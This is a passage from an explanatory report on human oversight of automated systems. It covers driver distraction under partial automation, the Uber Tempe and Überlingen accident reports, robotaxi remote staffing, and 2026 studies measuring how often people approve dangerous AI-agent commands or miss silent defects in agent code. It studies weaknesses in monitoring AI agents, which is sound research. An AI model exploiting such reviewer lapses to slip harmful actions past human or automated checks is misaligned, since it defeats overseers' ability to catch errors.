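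Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, cite simulator studies suggesting that side tasks can protect drivers against the fatigue that builds up while a car drives itself, and one group of researchers has proposed using such tasks to counter it. They also cite studies in which complex tasks distracted drivers and made them slow to resume control. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides side tasks into those that counteract fatigue and those that cause it.

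The takeover data allow a rough estimate of when a task helps more than it hurts. A hands-free visual task adds 0.29 seconds to the average takeover, and having the eyes closed adds 1.19 seconds. If the task's only benefit is to keep some drivers from closing their eyes, it must prevent this in more than about 24% of takeovers (0.29 divided by 1.19) to shorten the average takeover. Few drivers are that sleepy on a morning commute, but some might be after three hours at night. A handheld device adds 1.33 seconds, which is more than closed eyes add, so by this measure it never shortens the average takeover.

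This estimate is crude. The eyes-closed figure comes from five or fewer studies, and participants with their eyes closed were not necessarily asleep. A sleeping driver may not respond at all, which would make preventing sleep much more valuable than the estimate suggests. The estimate also assumes that an alarm will sound. At Level 2 it may not, and a driver who is awake but watching a film could then be as useless as one who is asleep.

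It is also unclear whether ordinary Level 2 driving makes people sleepier. Cooper and colleagues filmed drivers on their daily commutes and saw no more yawning, heavy eyelids or nodding heads when the automation was on than on days when they had told the drivers not to use it.

### What drivers do on real roads

Drivers are often distracted even without automation, so the useful question about Level 2 is how much distraction the automation adds. Cooper and colleagues cite a large American study that used cameras in people's own cars and found some visible distraction in 52% of ordinary driving.

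In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated (Level 2) driving with manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, by about half a standard deviation. Their mental workload was about the same whether they supervised the car or drove it themselves. Side tasks such as texting were more common with automation, but mainly in simulators, where the difference was 0.76 standard deviations. On real roads it was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

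Only three groups of simulator drivers contributed to that larger figure, and Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished. The gap between simulators and roads may still be real, because picking up a phone is more tempting in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt anyone.

Cooper and colleagues designed their study to solve a problem that affects most studies of drivers on real roads. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they tend to do so in easy conditions, which is also when they tend to use their phones. A researcher who compares automated with manual stretches of the same journey may therefore attribute phone use to the automation when light traffic caused it.

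Thirty commuters who had never used Level 2 automation each drove one of five car models to and from work for six to eight weeks. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on motorways whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive by hand. Observers then coded 297 hours of video, with tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on. Drivers used the automation for more than 70% of the time when they were free to, and used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks.

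The findings depended on the comparison. Drivers texted more with the automation on than in the stretches where they had chosen to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on the days when they *had* to drive by hand. The only clear increase was in listening to the radio, which the researchers do not consider a serious safety concern. Phone use rose from week to week, but this happened on manual days too. Drivers texted unusually little in the first week, perhaps because the car was new to them and a camera was pointed at them.

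These results are only partly reassuring. With 30 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate increase in texting. The drivers also knew that someone would watch the video. And the same phone use may be more dangerous when the car is driving itself, since a driver who has been steering by hand at least knows what the car was just doing.

### How distraction grows over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has reached more worrying conclusions in its work with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an early study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Drivers counted as disengaged if they handled a phone or other electronics or took both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, they were more than twice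 as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start, partly because they took both hands off the wheel more often. Once they were used to the system, the likelihood that they had neither hand on the wheel was over 12 times what it was in manual driving.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the pattern would hold in three groups totalling 29 drivers. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so each group had a slightly different version. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. In the third group, the rates were high from the start and stayed high. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that these drivers were distracted more than 30% of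 the time they were using the system.

The third group may have been unusual from the start. Its nine members held a phone during 9% of all their motorway driving, compared with 2% or less in the other groups, and one of them sometimes steered with a leg even when the lane-keeping was off. Their training also differed. They heard about the system's benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it, while the first two groups heard mainly about where it worked and what its limits were. With so few drivers, nobody can tell whether the training, the software or a few individuals caused the difference, but employers who introduce a system to its overseers by praising it should be aware that the training may have contributed.

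Cooper and colleagues' objection applies here, because the Volvo drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Reagan and colleagues partly dealt with it by counting only motorway driving at more than 25 miles an hour. That choice also does not easily explain the increase over time, unless drivers were learning to save the system for quieter roads. The two sets of findings seem compatible with a modest real effect that varies widely from person to person and only begins to appear within a few weeks.

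Longer studies have not settled the matter. Vasta and Biondi describe a study by Dunn and colleagues that followed two groups of drivers for at least a year. The 30 drivers in one group were more likely to do visual or manual side tasks with Level 2 automation than without it, and looked away from the road more. The 120 in the other group showed neither change. According to Cooper and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues' explanation is that people go through phases. At first they are learning the system and don't trust it enough to do anything else, and they begin to turn their attention elsewhere only later. If that is right, almost any oversight arrangement will look safe in a week-long trial.

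### What attention reminders teach

Most Level 2 cars try to detect when the driver has stopped supervising. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people responded to such a system during their first month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car sensed whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it sensed none for too long, it flashed a blue light and displayed an instruction. If the driver did nothing, it added one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

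The drivers got 3,858 reminders over 1,233 trips, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. As the weeks passed, they responded faster and let fewer reminders escalate. But they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, so they set off more initial reminders. Quartz reports that initial reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. Malay Mail (2024) reports that drivers typically responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel.

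Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and were using the gaps in it. They find this somewhat encouraging, because people who can learn a system's limits could also learn safer habits from a stricter system. These drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Turning force is a poor measure of attention, because drivers can nudge the wheel without paying attention and can hold it without triggering the sensor. According to Quartz, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during roughly half of the reminders but didn't move it enough for the sensor to register.

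Anyone who counted only escalations would have concluded that supervision was improving. The same could happen in an office where overseers have to click a button every ten minutes to show that they are still watching. They would get quicker at clicking without necessarily watching more closely, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could fill in a log without noticing the readings. Cooper and colleagues found that a few of their commuters got several warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence by touching the wheel.

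### Phones under Tesla's supervised system, and what Level 3 allows

Tesla has since moved away from steering force as its main check. Its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2 and relies mostly on a cabin camera that tracks where the driver is looking. In October 2025, Tesla's finance chief said that the owners of about 12% of the company's cars had paid for it.

In December 2025, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said in reply to a question on X that the newest version allowed texting at the wheel, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and a company cannot lift such a ban by relaxing its reminders. The statement also blurs the two bargains. If the car's software determines when traffic is calm enough for texting, it has taken over part of the watching, as a Level 3 car does. But the driver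 is still responsible for catching its mistakes and is not promised an alarm.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had found that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Drivers have to notice such failures without help. A car approaching a red light at 40 miles an hour covers about 54 metres in three seconds, and many people take at least that long to read a short message.

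Drivers using Level 3 systems are explicitly allowed to do side tasks, but within narrow limits. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021 under UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, and Nevada and California accepted it in 2023. BMW followed with a Level 3 system in Germany in 2024. Drivers may watch a film or browse the web on the car's own screen, but they may not sleep, because they must be able to take over.

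Regulation 157 fits the takeover research fairly well. After a takeover request, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, which matches the longer of the two estimates above. Anything playing on the car's own display must also stop as soon as the request begins, so the driver has nothing to put down and no reason to keep watching. Based on their data, Zhang and colleagues similarly advised against handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover was possible, and thought a mounted display might be safer.

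An employer could copy this by having an alarm save and close the overseer's spreadsheet, so that leaving the side work would take no time or willpower. This would not help if a failure raised no alarm.

### How far drivers resemble employees

The drivers in the road studies chose when to be distracted, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that they put off other tasks when conditions got harder. An overseer with an hourly quota of emails has less freedom to wait for a quiet moment, so the road studies probably understate the harm of assigned side work in this respect.

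Simulator participants are more like employees, since an experimenter tells them what to do and they try to do it well. But they usually do one task continuously, and few jobs are like that. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people in a simulated Level 3 car, varying the kinds of side task and how often people switched between them. Both significantly affected how well people took over driving. Results from someone playing a single game may therefore poorly predict how well an overseer takes over when moving between emails, a spreadsheet and a phone call.

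In other ways, employees should do better than private drivers. An employer can select and train its overseers, watch how they work and take away their phones. The Volvo drivers had about 90 minutes of training, which is more than most car buyers get, and nobody corrected them afterwards. Professional overseers also know that they could lose their jobs over a failure that happens while they are on duty.

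Private drivers have the strongest motive to watch the road, because a crash could hurt them. Some still looked away, even though the system's manual told them not to and nobody was paying them to do anything else. An employee with no assigned side work might therefore still not give oversight their full attention, because people find other things to do. An employee watching ten driverless taxis from an office has even less reason to pay attention, because a crash would not hurt them.

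## Accident reports: when watching was combined with other duties

Some employers have given professional overseers extra duties in jobs where a missed failure could kill someone. After a fatal accident, investigators can examine video, computer logs and duty rosters, and question the managers who wrote the rosters. They can describe one overseer's situation in more detail than most experimenters can, but only after something has gone wrong.

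### How Uber merged two jobs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes how that employee came to be alone.

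When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. The other, called the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, the event tagger also called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in touch with the base.

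In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made tagging simpler, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. At the time of the crash, the Tempe site had 254 operators and 40 cars. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff could crew twice as many cars per shift.

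The single operator had four duties:

- to monitor the road and the automated system;
- to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake;
- to take control in an emergency;
- to notice unusual events and record them on the tablet.

Only the last of these was side work, and it was mild compared with the side work in the laboratory experiments. It had features that a designer might choose to minimize harm. It concerned the same road the operator was supposed to be watching, it could wait until conditions were safe, and while the car was moving, the tablet accepted only notes that took one or two touches.

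### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and from then on nothing blocked the operator's view of her. The operator had less time than that to act, because the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look only at their own lane, and it needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

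The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it, so a single glance took up the time she had to respond. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, including seven glances of at least 3 seconds. Over the whole trip, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

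The car did little to help the operator. Its software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

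Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other, and it relied on a person to brake in an emergency instead. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control 3 seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. One quick response proves little, but drivers in the takeover experiments also responded faster when the car prompted them to.

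### Did the extra duty distract her?

After that alert, the operator recorded the event on the tablet. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but its log shows no use after that entry. Records from the streaming provider show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her. On this evidence, tagging events on the tablet did not take her eyes off the road.

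The merger removed the person in the passenger seat, who, according to the NTSB, might have spotted the danger and also served as a reminder to the operator of her responsibilities. The second role may have mattered more here, because few people would play a television show beside a working colleague. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other for breaking the rules, but when an operator alone in a car breaks them, no colleague is there to see it.

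The NTSB also criticised the extra duty, concluding that the merger had increased the demands on the operator, who now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. That is a reasonable objection to the job as Uber designed it, but it does not explain this crash. The NTSB made the criticism in its findings, separately from its formal statement of probable cause, which listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

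In the account given by the operator's lawyers, side work was much more to blame. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, argued that she was only listening to the show, which was playing over the car's Bluetooth from a personal phone on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was a work phone, which Uber required her to monitor constantly for messages from headquarters. If they were right, she was looking down at work her employer had given her. Communicating with the base had previously been partly the second person's job.

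The lawyers wrote the letter to demand that prosecutors drop the case, so it presents one side. They said the video supported them because the work phone had a black case and the personal phone a gold one. But the operator had told the NTSB that her company phone was on the passenger seat and that she had put a personal phone in her purse. No trial settled the matter. According to the news story *Uber self driving fatal crash safety driver plead guilty*, she pleaded guilty to one count of endangerment and received three years' probation.

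The dispute matters because the remedy depends on which account is true. If she was watching television, Uber needed to enforce its ban on phones, but stricter enforcement would not have helped if she was reading messages from headquarters, because the company itself was sending them.

### Cameras that nobody checked

Every test car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video. Uber could not document how often its managers made spot checks, and said that managers usually made them only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

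She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria measures how much of the time an operator watches the road. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers neglect care because they cannot measure it, but Uber could have measured it fairly cheaply. Watching ten minutes of video from each of the 254 operators every week would have taken a supervisor about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job. That would have cost little compared with the wages saved by removing a person from every car.

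Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat now only had to watch and take over when necessary, while the other took the notes and also watched. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour.

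By adding a second person, Uber in effect brought back a dedicated overseer, and the NTSB welcomed the change. But Uber made so many other changes at the same time that even a perfect safety record afterwards could not have shown how much the second person contributed.

### Überlingen: three aircraft and two workstations

On a quiet night, much of an air traffic controller's job is to watch for a rare conflict between aircraft and step in in time. This is similar to overseeing an automated system, although controllers direct human pilots, and their employers face the same temptation to combine posts.

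On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains how he came to be working alone. Zurich had once scheduled three controllers for the night shift, so that two could work while the third took a break. When traffic was light, the third controller unofficially began to take longer breaks. The air traffic control company, which was short of staff, later reduced the shift to two controllers, but the long breaks continued, leaving only one controller working.

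Nobody seems to have decided that one controller was enough. The company had no written procedure for working alone at night and had not assessed the risk, but its managers had known about the practice and tolerated it for years. An overseer can therefore end up with extra duties without anyone comparing the savings with the danger, although the break-even calculation assumes that firms make this comparison.

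That night the controller was doing the work of two radar controllers, as well as part of the work of a supervisor and a system manager, who normally went home at about 11 p.m. He had only three aircraft to handle, but one of them, a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, required a separate radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. He had to move between two workstations to speak to the different crews.

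Technicians were also working on the equipment. They had switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup telephone had a fault. Their work had disabled the radar screen's visual warning of converging aircraft, and the controller did not know this.

In the last five minutes before the collision, the Zurich controller paid more attention to the Airbus than to the other two aircraft, which were converging at the same altitude. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a warning and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict himself and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend.

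Seven seconds after he began that instruction, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two planes told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both planes descended. The controller had seen the Russian plane begin to descend and had turned back to the Airbus, whose crew was calling him again. He did not hear the cargo crew report that they were descending, partly because a call from the Airbus overlapped with theirs.

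The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew descended against the advice of their own equipment. The underlying causes it listed were the company's failure to keep every open workstation staffed, its tolerance of nights with one active controller, and unclear and contradictory rules about the collision-avoidance equipment. The BFU blamed the combined duties far more directly than the NTSB did in its findings on Tempe. The recordings support the BFU's view, because they show that the Airbus took up the controller's attention while the other two planes converged.

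Even so, combined duties may not have been enough to cause the accident. The BFU calculated that the visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time for a simple instruction. A busy controller with a working alarm would probably have coped. The BFU also thought that, on a normal quiet night, a controller working alone was more likely to lose track of the traffic from having too little to do than from having too much.

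When a controller worked alone during the day, Zurich's rules required a supervisor to check the traffic load frequently and required that the controller could get help in time. At night the controller was also the acting supervisor, so he was responsible for noticing his own overload. His colleague was resting out of earshot, and the BFU thought the controller would probably have been reluctant to disturb him. In 2003 the BFU recommended having at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with additional staff to cover breaks and approaches to Friedrichshafen.

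A Swiss court later convicted three of the company's managers and the leader of the maintenance project. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator in the car. Blaming an overseer makes sense if they could have done the job but watched television instead. But the Zurich controller was trying to do several jobs at once, in a system that his managers had allowed to develop.

### Lexington and Washington: paperwork and extra traffic

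On 27 August 2006, before dawn, the crew of a regional jet at Lexington, Kentucky, tried to take off from the wrong runway. It was about 3,500 feet long, half the length of the correct one. The plane ran off the end and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. The only controller on duty was handling both the tower and the radar. After clearing the plane for take-off, he had turned away from the window to count the night's traffic, an administrative task.

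In its 2007 report on the crash, the NTSB found that the controller missed the crew's mistake because he was doing a lower-priority task that could have waited until he had handed the flight over. Side work displaced oversight much more clearly here than in Tempe. The task, counting traffic, is otherwise fairly safe side work because a controller can stop at any moment and lose nothing. But the controller has to know when to stop, and there was no alarm to alert him that the plane was on the wrong runway.

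The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the pilots, who had failed to check which runway they were on, and did not name the controller's paperwork as the cause. Managers had scheduled one controller for the night, contrary to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance calling for two, but the NTSB could not determine whether this had contributed. It also found that the controller was probably tired and that he did not consistently watch take-offs, so he might not have been looking out of the window even without the paperwork.

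On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower usually assigned them to separate controllers until later in the evening. The controller's extra duty was to watch and direct more traffic, as it is for a remote operator who takes on more robotaxis.

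In January 2026, the NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA, for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also faulted the helicopter crew and the Army, and it cited the high workload of the combined positions, which had led the tower team to lose track of the situation and give neither crew a safety alert. The NTSB could not tell whether a second controller would have made a difference at Lexington, but it concluded that combining the positions in Washington had made the controllers perform worse.

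### What accident reports can and cannot establish

These investigations are good evidence of how employers came to give overseers extra work. Uber gave up the second person in each test car so that it could run more cars, and staff shortages and habit reduced a night shift in Zurich from three controllers to one. No laboratory experiment could have revealed either process. Investigators can also often establish what the overseer was doing at the time, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and rule out explanations that would otherwise seem obvious. Without the tablet's log, many people would probably have concluded that tagging had distracted Uber's operator, especially since she said she had been using the tablet.

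Accident reports don't show how often combining watching with other duties works well, because nobody investigates a shift on which nothing happens. If the Zurich control centre had only one controller working on nearly every quiet night, nearly every quiet-night accident there would happen with one controller working, even if a second would have made no difference. To find out whether a second controller helps, we would have to compare accident rates with one controller and with two, but accidents are too rare at any single control centre for that.

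Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the night of the crash. That count does not separate trips with one operator from trips with two, but suppose that all of them had one. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a fatal crash happens once in 200,000 trips when the operator only watches and once in 100,000 when the operator has other duties too. The chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 trips is then about 22% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one. Because a crash is less than twice as likely at the higher rate, a single crash is weak evidence about which rate is correct.

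Near misses are more common than accidents and could provide better evidence, but they raise the same problem. The BFU mentions two near misses in Zurich while controllers were working alone under the daytime rules. It also describes a 2001 incident in which the controller from the Überlingen accident let two aircraft get too close while working alone. The Swiss authorities were concerned about the daytime practice, and the company replied that it was common in other countries. Neither side could settle the argument without knowing how many shifts had passed safely with one controller and how many near misses had happened with two.

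Accident reports also describe inattentive overseers who had no second job. The NTSB cites crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, in which drivers of partly automated cars were inattentive and relied too much on the automation. An investigator who finds an inattentive person in a merged post therefore still has to show that the merger contributed to the inattention. The recordings from Zurich show this fairly well, but the evidence from Tempe shows it only for the loss of the second person.

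### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have gone further than Uber did and removed the operator from the car, though people in remote offices can still help. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time. Its fleet then had about 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging.

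Waymo's staff are not supposed to watch the cars, so this ratio is less alarming than it would be if they were. When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to a staff member, who looks at the camera images and answers. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the advice. In the terms used earlier, this is review, not monitoring. Cars that have not sent a question need no attention, so the main danger of having so many is that their questions will have to wait.

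On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

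A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If each question takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour. If 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, the staff are busy only 36% of the time, and a manager might well think there are too many of them. If 1,000 of the cars then drive into a blackout and each start sending a question every five minutes, the total rises to 14,000 an hour. The backlog grows by 5,600 every hour until the cars send fewer questions or more people start answering.

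During a power cut, many cars need help at once, so their requests arrive in a burst that the queueing formula does not allow for. Similarly, in Zurich, the same maintenance work disabled both the telephones and the visual warning just as the controller needed them. A company that sets its staffing by the average number of requests will have too few people in these situations.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but only because people would check fewer of the cars' decisions. The change is sensible if people nearly always confirmed the cars' plans, but riskier if they often corrected them.

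Remote staff who only answer a car's questions also cannot catch a failure that the car does not detect. Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults on the night its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and the impact came 1.2 seconds after the system first predicted a collision that it could not steer around. Even if the car had been able to send questions to a remote office, nothing would have triggered one in time, however many people were there to answer.

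## Experiments on people who review AI work while getting a job done

A developer who approves an AI agent's commands is also trying to finish a project of their own, unlike a remote worker who answers a robotaxi's questions. In 2026, several research teams tested how well people in the developer's position catch an AI's errors. Most of the errors got through, but it is harder to tell how much the reviewers' other work contributed.

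### One dangerous command per session

The largest test appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which makes that coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but weren't told which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

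The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check let through, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the 1,053 testers to the automated check would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands.

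Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the check doing well. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the check blocked in this study, so readers cannot weigh the catch rates against false alarm rates.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation for this decline is habituation, meaning that people stop reading prompts closely once they have seen many like them. Habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the misses, though, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Some of the decline may also come from a change in the mix of testers. If they worked at their own pace, those who approved everything unread would have reached their fiftieth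 prompt sooner than those who read carefully, and so could make up more of the later results.

Every tester was coding as well as reviewing, and Anthropic had no group of dedicated reviewers to compare them with, so the trial did not measure how coding affected their reviewing. Dedicated reviewers might have stopped 80% of the same commands, which would mean that coding greatly weakened oversight, or only 15%, which would mean that it made almost no difference.

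Unfamiliar code is another possible cause, because someone new to a project may not know which folders matter. Low stakes may also have contributed, since the testers had no files of their own to lose and someone in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing in it is worth protecting. People working on their own code might be more careful because they have more to lose, or less careful if knowing about the evaluation had kept the testers alert.

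### Checks that do not expose the defect

Judging a finished piece of code takes minutes, not the few seconds needed to read an approval prompt, and a reviewer can be busy the whole time without learning whether the code is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks in which an agent wrote a function to a list of requirements. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the error. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent until they were satisfied.

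The study distinguishes three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people observably do to check the work, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

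There were 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In most of the others they did plenty of checking, as a count of how far they got shows:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
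| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further tasks, participants fixed the defect without a targeted check of this kind.

In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. A participant had to spot it in the code or test a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which adds a check to the record without requiring the person to think about what could be wrong.

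Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating. They averaged 4.14 when people caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. An employer would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they were, and would conclude from counting their tests that oversight had worked in 65 of 71 cases.

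These participants had to deliver the function, so in a mild sense they were reviewing their own project, but they had no second task. Their 39% is therefore closer to what a dedicated reviewer might achieve on code like this. It is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because looking for a hidden defect is different from looking for an obviously dangerous command, and because a third of the tasks had a silent defect, which made errors far more common than at work. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort.

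Programming skill seems to have mattered a good deal. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Taking away beginners' other work would not teach them what to test. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed.

Time probably mattered too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Part of that gap is the time needed to fix a defect after finding it. Still, a developer who wants to be back at their own code within five minutes is unlikely to do the kind of checking that worked. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said that when very busy, they might not even realise they had stopped evaluating the AI's output.

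Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results from the first. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and they were more likely to understand what the checks showed. A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success is enough to restore trust.

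### Running several agents at once

Some developers fill the time they spend waiting for an agent by starting another one. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who described doing this, most commonly with three agents at once. Nobody had assigned them the extra agents. They found running several agents tiring, sometimes forgot what they had asked an agent to do, and sometimes discovered that one had been waiting for an answer.

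Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to make this easier. It separates tasks that agents can do at the same time from tasks that would conflict, logs what each agent has done, and shows every agent's status on a dashboard that flashes when an agent needs help. Sixteen developers at the researchers' company each coded for two 20-minute blocks, one with the tool and one without. Each block had six tickets, which are small, separate pieces of work. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and which project the developers used the tool on.

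| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

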